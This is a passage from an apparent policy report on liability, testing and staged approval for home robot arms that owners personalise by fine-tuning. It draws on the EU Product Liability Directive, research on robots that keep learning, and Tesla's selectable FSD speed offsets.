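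The directive also requires courts to consider how a product's ability to keep learning affects its safety. According to the preamble, in the text published by the Council of the European Union, if a product's design allows it to start behaving in unexpected ways, its manufacturer remains responsible for any harm that results. This makes the timing of the defect less important, because if the arm could always learn to come too close, there is a good argument that it was already defective on the day of the sale.

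A manufacturer also has a defence if scientific knowledge was not advanced enough to reveal the defect while the product was in its control, though some EU countries may exclude this defence. The test is the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, not what the manufacturer knew. Researchers had shown by 2022 that a simulated feeding robot could learn the wrong reward from tens of thousands of comparisons, so a manufacturer could hardly claim that this kind of failure was undiscoverable.

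Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control can become liable as its manufacturer, but only if they then make it available on the market or put it into service. Both terms require a commercial activity, so an owner who tunes a robot arm at home is protected. A care home that retrained its arms without permission would not be, though it could still escape liability by proving that the defect was in a part its modification did not affect. This defence works well for a machine with separate parts, but would be difficult to use after fine-tuning, which can affect almost any behaviour of the network.

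Suppose that a tuned arm spills hot tea on a visitor. Courts have not yet applied the new rules, but the likely results are:

| How the arm changed | Who is probably liable under the directive |
|---|---|
| The owner chose between hand-overs that the manufacturer's software offered | The manufacturer, because its own software made the change |
| A care home retrained the arm with the manufacturer's tool and permission | The manufacturer, because it authorised the change |
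| A care home substantially modified the arm on its own computer, without permission | The care home, and perhaps also the manufacturer if the original design was defective |
| The owner loaded weights that a company had supplied for the arm | The company, if its weights were defective, and perhaps the manufacturer |
| The owner loaded free weights that a hobbyist had published | Possibly nobody, although the visitor may have a claim under national negligence law |

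The case in the last row resembles the home-built insulin systems. The directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, so an injured person would usually have no claim under it against the volunteers who wrote the code.

The meaning of "control" is uncertain in the middle row. According to the preamble, a manufacturer does not consent to the connection of a component merely by making it technically possible. But a product remains within the manufacturer's control while the manufacturer can still send it updates, which is true of almost every connected robot. The manufacturer of the care home's arm could therefore argue that it never agreed to the retraining, and the care home could reply that the arm had never left the manufacturer's control.

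The directive also bars a company from escaping liability to an injured person through a contract that says owners tune the arm at their own risk. Its preamble adds that warnings can't make an otherwise defective product safe. If the owner contributes to a visitor's injury, the manufacturer still owes the visitor full compensation. If the owner is injured, a court may reduce the compensation for the owner's own negligence, which might include ignoring a safety update. It would be harder to find an owner negligent for answering the question on the screen.

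Most claimants would find it difficult to prove a defect in a neural network, so the directive makes it easier. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if the manufacturer fails to comply. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect is likely, and the manufacturer can try to disprove it. Claimants don't have to explain how the AI works. A manufacturer that had kept every tuned version and its test results could defend itself more easily, though the same records could show that it had ignored a warning.

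Learning can also extend the period of liability. Claims normally expire ten years after a product goes on the market. Under the preamble, if continuous learning amounts to a substantial modification, the product counts as newly available from the time of that modification, and a new ten-year period begins. The period could restart several times for a robot that keeps learning. It is unclear whether the same reasoning would bring a robot arm sold before 9 December 2026 under the new directive if it was substantially modified afterwards.

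### Should the law regulate modifiers or the original developers?

Rules for a few large manufacturers are easier to enforce than rules for everyone who might retrain their products. The same is true of foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other developers adapt. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) examines whether lawmakers should regulate the people who modify these models (downstream developers) or the companies that built them (upstream developers).

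The case for regulating modifiers is that they choose the change and know how they plan to use the modified system. Without such rules, they could undo the safety measures that the law requires of the original developer. Williams and colleagues suggest that regulators could require some modifiers to test for dangerous new abilities and report incidents. But modifiers range from individuals to large corporations, so rules that suit a corporation could be impossible for an individual to follow. Many modifiers also lack the information about the original model that they would need to find the risks.

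Original developers usually have more money and expertise than the users who modify their systems. The law could make developers restrict certain modifications or build in safeguards that survive tuning. But they can't predict every use, and a developer that is liable for everyone else's changes may forbid most of them. Regulators would also have little power to act against a user who got around the safeguards.

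Williams and colleagues recommend starting with voluntary guidance for both original developers and modifiers, and including modification risks in any rules for the developers. They would add duties for modifiers only where modifiers could still raise the risk to an unacceptable level. This order is reasonable for foundation models, where the modifier is often another company. The case for it is even stronger for home robots, because the manufacturer can build limits into the only tool most owners will ever use to modify them.

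The EU's rules for general-purpose models leave part of this question open. *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), an analysis by the law firm Orrick, points out that neither the AI Act nor the Commission's guidelines specifies who is responsible for modifications too small to make the modifier a provider. This seems to imply that the original provider is responsible, even if it had no part in them. Yet the Act does not require modifiers to tell the provider what they did.

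Orrick advises providers to fill the gap with contracts. A provider can require its customers to report modifications, allow audits, accept limits on fine-tuning and repay any fines that their breaches cause. These terms are practical between companies with lawyers. A robot manufacturer could not sensibly audit a customer's home or ask the customer to repay a regulator's fine, so it would have to rely on technical limits and on records the robot keeps automatically. Contracts also work less well for openly available models, because a provider that restricts modification too much can lose the AI Act's exemptions for open-source models.

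European politicians disagree about whether AI needs further liability rules. The Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new legislation, arguing that AI companies should answer for harm as other manufacturers do. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already provides a full set of rules and that Europe needs less regulation. The AI Act can impose duties and fines, but these do not by themselves compensate people who have been harmed.

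The Product Liability Directive already provides much of what the Socialists and Greens want for physical injuries from robots. The gap is larger for other harms, because discrimination and purely financial losses do not by themselves give anyone a claim under the directive. If a retailer retuned its recruitment software and unfairly rejected an applicant, the applicant would need to rely on other laws and might struggle to find out whether the retailer or the software company caused the problem. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Brando Benifei, a Socialist member, talks to Jahangir (2026) about the difficulty of assigning responsibility along the chain of companies.

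### Should a maker answer for tuning that it invited?

The manufacturer of the drink-serving arm decides which two hand-overs to show the owner, how to turn the owner's choice into a reward, and how far tuning may change the policy. It can test the result on thousands of simulated people, while the owner sees only two short clips. It also profits from selling an arm that adapts. These are strong reasons to hold the manufacturer responsible for the foreseeable results of tuning, even if the owner made every choice between clips.

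Manufacturers can reply that they don't know what happens in each home. An owner may have an unusual condition, let a child answer the questions, or make choices that no reasonable tester would have predicted. If the manufacturer had to pay for every outcome, it might remove personalisation, and people with disabilities would lose the most. Careful owners would also pay higher prices to cover the injuries of careless ones.

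The cost argument is weaker than it first appears. If tuning caused one serious injury a year among 10,000 owners and compensation averaged €200,000 (illustrative figures), the cost spread across all owners would be €20 each per year. The full amount could ruin an owner who had to pay it alone. The manufacturer can also reduce injuries by improving the software, which an individual owner can't do.

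The argument about unpredictable owners is stronger, but it applies to fewer cases than manufacturers might claim. Before selling the arm, a manufacturer could simulate owners with simple, consistent tastes. One would always choose the quicker hand-over, another the closer one and another the one with the fullest cup. The manufacturer could let each of them tune the arm for a simulated year and then check how its behaviour had changed. A rise in speed from 0.25 to 0.40 metres per second would appear within about four rounds. The manufacturer could not credibly call that rise unforeseeable, whether or not it had run the test.

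It is fair for an owner who deliberately defeats a limit to bear more of the responsibility. Somebody who opens the casing and replaces the controller to make the arm faster knows that they are changing the machine. But a manufacturer should expect some owners to try to get around limits. If a setting in a hidden menu is enough to remove the speed limit, a court could reasonably find that the poor protection was itself a defect.

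## How would these rules apply to a robot that learns one person's preferences?

Suppose the owner of the drink-serving arm changes it in four ways over a year. First, they choose a higher speed within the tested range. Next, they pick the hand-over they prefer from each of several pairs, and the software uses these choices to update its learned reward and retrain the policy. Their daughter then guides the arm through a few dozen hand-overs, and the software trains an adapter on her demonstrations. Finally, they ask the arm to bring their evening tablets.

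The table applies the rules from earlier sections to these changes. An asterisk marks what a rule states, though the rule may concern aircraft or high-risk AI and not bind this arm. Everything else is an inference.

| Change | Claims affected | Trigger met | Tests due | Who performs them | Can it be undone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed near the person goes from 0.15 to 0.20 m/s (tested band: 0.10 to 0.25) | Stopping distance, contact force, spilling | None, if the setting stays within its approved limits* | None at home | The manufacturer tests the whole band before sale | Yes, by choosing the old value |
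| Reward update from pairwise choices, then retraining | Every claim that depends on the policy's weights | Raised risk or accumulated change, if a safety result is worse than the approved version's. Learning that the provider determined in advance needs no new assessment* | A check of the reward, then simulation, behaviour and home tests | The manufacturer's software | Yes, if the software restores both the old reward and the old policy |
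| Adapter trained on home demonstrations | The same claims, plus any assumption about the training data | Changed assumption, because nobody has checked these demonstrations | Screening of the demonstrations, then the same tests as for the reward update | The manufacturer's software, and a technician if a result is unclear | Yes, by removing the adapter and checking the weights |
| New task: handing over medicine | All of them, plus new claims about the right medicine, dose and time | Changed purpose. If the provider did not foresee it, this is a substantial modification* | A new hazard analysis and a new conformity assessment* | The manufacturer, with an independent assessor where the law requires one* | The manufacturer can disable the task but can't reverse a wrong dose |

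The asterisk in the first row refers to aviation's conditions for user-modifiable software. The other asterisks refer to the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, which would apply directly only if the arm were a high-risk medical device. If it were ordinary machinery, the Machinery Regulation's narrower definition would apply instead.

Unlike the other changes, the reward update allows an early check. Software can read the reward's scores directly, so the manufacturer can compare two hand-overs that differ only in distance. Suppose a hand-over that stops 0.30 metres from the owner's face scores 0.8, and one that stops at 0.20 metres scores 2.0. By the Bradley–Terry formula in the first section, the reward predicts a 77% chance that the owner would choose the closer one. Training the policy on this reward would push the arm towards the owner's face, so the software can discard the reward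 before the arm moves. A reward that passes this check can still produce a bad policy, so the other tests are still necessary.

For the adapter, the software can replay each demonstration and reject any that breaks a limit, but it can't detect what the demonstrations leave out. If the owner never coughed while the daughter was teaching the arm, none of her examples shows it pausing for a cough. Even a large set of safe examples may not be enough. *CarryOn* (2026) reports tests of a π0.5 policy that other researchers had trained on 19,664 safe demonstrations. In scenes where the arm had to avoid objects or hands, the policy still broke at least one safety constraint in 52.6% of episodes.

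A new task can make an existing safety limit inadequate. In *Embodiment Meets Environment* (2026), researchers fine-tuned π0.5 on 300 demonstrations of cutting and peeling, and set the robot to stop if the measured force exceeded a limit. They left the unconstrained version out of the trials with sharp tools because it was too dangerous for participants. If the new task is bringing someone tablets, the hazard has almost nothing to do with the arm's force or speed. A list of permitted tasks would block an explicit request for medicine, but the owner could get around it by putting the tablets in a cup and asking for the cup.

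### Too many versions to review

Older industries can review changes one at a time because they make relatively few. RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, issues about 50,000 approvals a year for vehicles and components, according to RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*. If 10,000 owners tuned their robot arms every week, they would create 520,000 versions a year. Even at one hour per version, which is very little time to examine a neural network, reviewing them all would take about 300 full-time reviewers.

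The best available answer is to approve the procedure that produces the versions and have software test each version against fixed limits, as in the sample change plan. Kolhar (2026), who tests humanoid robots at Figure AI but was writing in a personal capacity, makes a similar argument in *We know how to build smarter robots*. For robots that learn from corrections, Kolhar recommends separately validating the mechanism that detects when the robot is uncertain and the mechanism that turns a correction into an update. Kolhar also recommends recording every correction, since each may reveal a weakness in the policy.

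A manufacturer could test the update procedure with simulated owners like those in the previous section. If 300 of them each tuned an arm for a year and every arm stayed within its limits, the manufacturer could be 95% confident that the procedure would fail for fewer than 1% of similar owners. With 10,000 customers, that could still mean almost 100 unsafe arms. If the tests on each version caught 90% of those, about ten would remain. Real owners have more complicated tastes than simulated ones, so the true number could be higher.

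*Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (Nguyen, Raha and colleagues, 2026) surveys robots that keep learning after deployment. It finds that developers increasingly put changes into small, reversible modules, which makes it easier to return to the baseline. It also finds that world models (learned simulators) are gradually replacing people in checking updates. That would solve the problem of having more updates than people can check, but the ManiGuard results are a reason for caution.

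### How learned behaviour drifts

Losses of learned behaviour are harder to notice than a gradual rise in speed. Suppose each weekly update makes the arm fail in 0.5% of the cough scenes it handled correctly the week before. In a test of 300 scenes, that is one or two new failures, which engineers might attribute to chance.

| Weekly updates | Scenes still handled correctly | Failures in 300 scenes, compared with the approved version |
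|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.5% | 1 or 2 |
| 10 | 95.1% | about 15 |
| 52 | 77.1% | about 69 |

A test that allowed up to three new failures compared with the previous week would pass about 93% of these updates. A comparison with the approved version would reveal the decline within a few weeks. Comparing with the previous week's version is still useful for finding out when a fault appeared, but it shouldn't be the basis for allowing the new version to run.

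*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) provides some experimental evidence of this kind of drift. Participants corrected a robot in ordinary language over five stages, and after each correction the robot updated the list of features used in its reward. The paper's method, FLEX, kept performing well once it had learned what the user wanted. The competing methods got worse as their lists filled with irrelevant features, and some moved the arm so erratically that participants watched it in simulation for their own safety. The experiment measured how well the robot followed people's wishes, so it is only indirect evidence about safety.

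Nguyen and colleagues argue that evaluators should follow a robot's whole history instead of testing a single version. They propose four measures, including a safety-regression rate. They find no standard benchmark for such robots and no existing system that explicitly prevents an update from removing a safety-critical ability.

Besides comparing every version with the baseline, a manufacturer could train each new adapter from the approved weights, using all the owner's choices so far. The new adapter would then inherit no damage from earlier rounds. This wouldn't stop drift caused by the choices themselves. An owner who picks the faster hand-over 500 times will still get a faster arm, so the limits have to stay in place.

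The baseline can also go out of date. If the owner develops a tremor, the approved hand-over may no longer be safe for them, even though the arm hasn't changed. So the manufacturer needs to check occasionally that the approved limits still suit the person, perhaps when a therapist or technician visits.

### What an owner can be expected to do

*Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Armin and colleagues, 2026) describes private homes with no formal staff on site, very little technical support and residents who may be unfamiliar with digital devices. Relatives often handle setup and repairs.

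Owners may also find it hard to judge what they have taught a robot. In *Longitudinal Robot Learning from Demonstration with Care Providers in a Home Environment* (2026), doctors, therapists, relatives and neighbours of older adults taught tasks to a pair of robot arms over three visits. The researchers measured how closely the participants' predictions matched what the arms then did. A manufacturer could run a similar test before relying on owners to approve an update.

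The manufacturer has to do the impact analysis in advance, but the owner can supply facts that the arm's sensors miss. The arm could ask whether anyone else has started using it, or whether the owner has a new chair. Before an update takes effect, the screen could show the change in plain terms, such as "The arm will arrive one second sooner". Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues recommend that people be able to review, pause and reset a robot's adaptations, including how closely it approaches them.

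These controls don't qualify the owner to assess safety. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026) points out that a robot can check whether its model of a user still fits, but can't detect some risks in itself, such as entrenched bias. An owner who has lived with the robot for a year may not notice them either. The manufacturer or an independent assessor should examine a random sample of tuned arms, including some whose owners are happy with them.

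### Safety records from a private home

A robot arm must keep a record of its behaviour so the manufacturer can find faults, and it must keep the owner's past choices so it can be trained from the approved weights. But its camera may capture someone eating, undressing or taking medicine, whereas an airliner's flight recorder captures people at work.

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues recommend processing data on the device, storing summaries instead of raw recordings, and showing people what the sensors are collecting. For the drink-serving arm, the weekly report to the manufacturer could consist of the version's hash, its test results, its highest speed and its closest distance to a face. Retraining the arm would require its recorded movements and the owner's choices, but usually no video of the room.

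Numbers alone may not explain an accident. The arm could keep the last 30 seconds of video in its own memory, overwrite it continuously, and save it only after a collision, an emergency stop or a button press. If a drink spilled and none of these happened, the video would be lost. A manufacturer would learn more from continuous recording, but many owners would reasonably refuse it, and some might cover the camera that the arm needs to find their face.

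### Tesla's selectable speeds

Driver-assistance systems offer the best-documented current example of regulators limiting a user's preferences. In October 2025 Tesla added a driving profile called Mad Max to its Full Self-Driving (Supervised) system. Tesla described it as faster and quicker to change lanes than its Hurry profile, according to Engadget's *Federal investigators are looking into Tesla's Mad Max mode*. Some drivers reported that it could exceed speed limits. The US road safety regulator asked Tesla for information but said the person behind the wheel was "fully responsible" (Claims Journal, 2025).

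European authorities concentrated on the range of speeds a driver could select. RDW approved FSD in April 2026 after more than 18 months of assessment, in which it carried out over 1,000 test runs and used data from 1.8 million kilometres of European driving. Drivers could set the car to exceed the speed limit by up to 50%. Where the limit is 100 kilometres per hour, they could set it to 150, and a car needs about 2.25 times as much distance to brake from 150 as from 100.

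Other authorities objected to this range despite RDW's tests. Sweden warned the EU not to approve the system unless it stopped exceeding speed limits, according to InsideEVs' *Tesla FSD Finally Reached Europe. Now Speed Limits May Slow Its Expansion*. The European Transport Safety Council, a campaign group, argued in *Tesla FSD speed offset function breaches UN and EU rules* (2026) that the setting was unlawful. Germany offered its support if Tesla capped the excess at 10%, and its transport ministry conceded that small excesses can help traffic flow, according to Nedelea's *Tesla FSD Just Got The Green Light From Germany*.

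Tesla requested the lower cap, and RDW approved it on 3 November 2026, according to Afonso (2026), in *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*. The setting now returns to zero each time the car starts, according to *荷兰RDW批准特斯拉欧洲FSD调整* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家. RDW concluded that the change had no adverse or unexpected effects and did not require amending the existing approval. It informed the nine other EU countries that had accepted its approval. EU member states may vote on EU-wide approval on 15 December, according to ETSC's *Q&A* (2026).

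The case resembles the first row of the table, because the driver selects a value and the network's weights stay the same. It shows that testing a band is not enough if other people reject the risk it allows. Visitors to a home did not choose the arm's speed, just as pedestrians did not choose the driver's. The automatic reset would also suit a shared robot, since the next person would not start with somebody else's fast setting. But an owner who struggles to use a touchscreen might have to ask for help restoring their setting every morning.

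RDW also monitors the system in use, and has temporarily required Tesla to report monthly instead of yearly. By June, nearly 40,000 cars had driven about 24 million kilometres with FSD in the Netherlands without what RDW called "relevant incidents". If the reports were complete, RDW could be 95% confident that the rate of such incidents was below about one in 8 million kilometres. Regulators can pool the results because the cars run broadly the same software, which would not be true of 10,000 differently tuned robot arms.

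### Home robots and fine-tuning services

Makers of home robots advertise that their robots can learn new tasks. 1X sells NEO, a $20,000 humanoid for household chores. *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you* (Merritt, 2025) describes NEO's soft body and slow movement, which limit how hard it can hit someone. In January 2026, 1X announced an update that it said would let NEO turn any request into a new ability, including with objects and in places it had never encountered (1X, 2026). Some of those requests would probably change the robot's purpose, as the request for medicine did.

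A 1X expert can also help NEO learn unfamiliar tasks by supervising it remotely in scheduled sessions, according to *1X Announces NEO Home Robot with AI Learning Capabilities for 2026 Delivery*, a summary by denysvitali. The expert could stop a dangerous attempt that a robot learning alone might continue, but would also see inside the home.

Companies that offer fine-tuning for language models can withdraw it altogether. OpenAI says it will restrict new self-serve fine-tuning jobs on 6 January 2027. According to a company email that a customer quoted in *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, existing tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires their base models. The customer suspected that OpenAI wanted to save money.

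This arrangement makes faults harder to repair. A customer who discovers in February 2027 that a tuned model no longer refuses requests it should refuse can stop using it or return to the base model, but won't be able to train it on corrective examples through the same service. When OpenAI retires the base model, the customer will need a new one, and the old safety results won't apply to it. A robot manufacturer that relied on another company for training could face the same problem, so it should keep its own copies of the approved weights and the means to retrain them.

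### Approving a robot in stages

Supporters of dynamic certification want regulators to replace a single yes-or-no decision with a list of approved combinations of use and context, which grows or shrinks as evidence accumulates. They compare it to drug approval, where a new medicine goes through increasingly broad trials. For the drink-serving arm, the stages might be:

| Stage | Setting | Purpose of the tests | What could follow |
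|---|---|---|---|
| Early | Simulation and laboratory | Check that the arm works as designed, and build a model of its hazards | Trials with volunteers |
| Transitional | A test kitchen, with staff ready to stop the arm | Look for failures by creating difficult situations | Cold drinks for seated adults at home |
| Confirmatory | Homes, with close monitoring at first | Measure real failures, and find where the arm's behaviour differs from what owners want | Hot drinks, or more freedom to tune |

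If monitoring revealed frequent spills, the regulator could also move the arm back a stage, limiting it to cold drinks while the manufacturer returned to the test kitchen.

The same approach could control which of the arm's movements owners may tune. At first, tuning might affect only its movement when it is more than 0.60 metres from anyone. After a year of good results, the regulator could let tuning change the side from which the arm approaches, and later its final movement towards the person, which is the most dangerous part of a hand-over. Before allowing that last step, the regulator would have evidence about tuned arms in real homes, which hardly exists today.

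Staged approval exposes the first owners to more risk than later owners, and many of the first owners of an assistive arm will have disabilities. Companies will also press regulators to add uses faster than they remove them, because customers notice when a robot loses an ability. A regulator could reduce this pressure by making each new permission expire unless the manufacturer supplies the evidence to renew it.

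### The case against heavy rules

People with disabilities may need adaptation more than anyone else. Someone who can't lean forward may be unable to drink from a cup that stops 0.30 metres away, so the approved arm, though safe, is useless to them. In a private home, they may otherwise have to wait for a carer, and Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues note that the gaps between visits are often long. A fair assessment would compare the risk of a closer hand-over with the risk of going without a drink for hours.

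Approval costs also fall most heavily on people with unusual needs. Suppose testing and approving a new kind of hand-over costs €500,000 (an illustrative figure). If 10,000 owners share the cost, each pays €50. If only 50 people need the hand-over, each would have to pay €10,000, and the manufacturer will probably not offer it.

Some of those people might then make unapproved changes. The home-built insulin systems in the previous section are the closest precedent, but robot owners would lack the quick feedback that those users had. An owner who loaded a stranger's weights into a robot arm could lose the manufacturer's tests, records and rollback procedure. It is unknown how many robot owners would do this, but a burdensome safeguard can fail to protect anyone if people avoid it. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues warn, for example, that care staff may switch off systems whose alerts disrupt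 their work.

This is a good argument for cheaper approval but a weaker one for looser limits. Someone who can't lean forward may also be unable to turn away from the arm or reach its stop button, so a faulty hand-over is more dangerous for them than for most people.

One compromise would be to approve a closer hand-over for individual owners. The manufacturer would test it once, at a lower speed, and keep it locked. Under the stopping rule in an earlier section, an arm that comes within 0.15 metres of a face should move at no more than about 0.17 metres per second. An occupational therapist would visit the owner, confirm that they need the closer hand-over, try it with cold water and unlock it for that person. The owner would pay for a visit instead of a full approval. Because the owner can't accept the risk on behalf of visitors, the arm would have to go back to 0.30 metres whenever it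 did not recognise the person in the chair.
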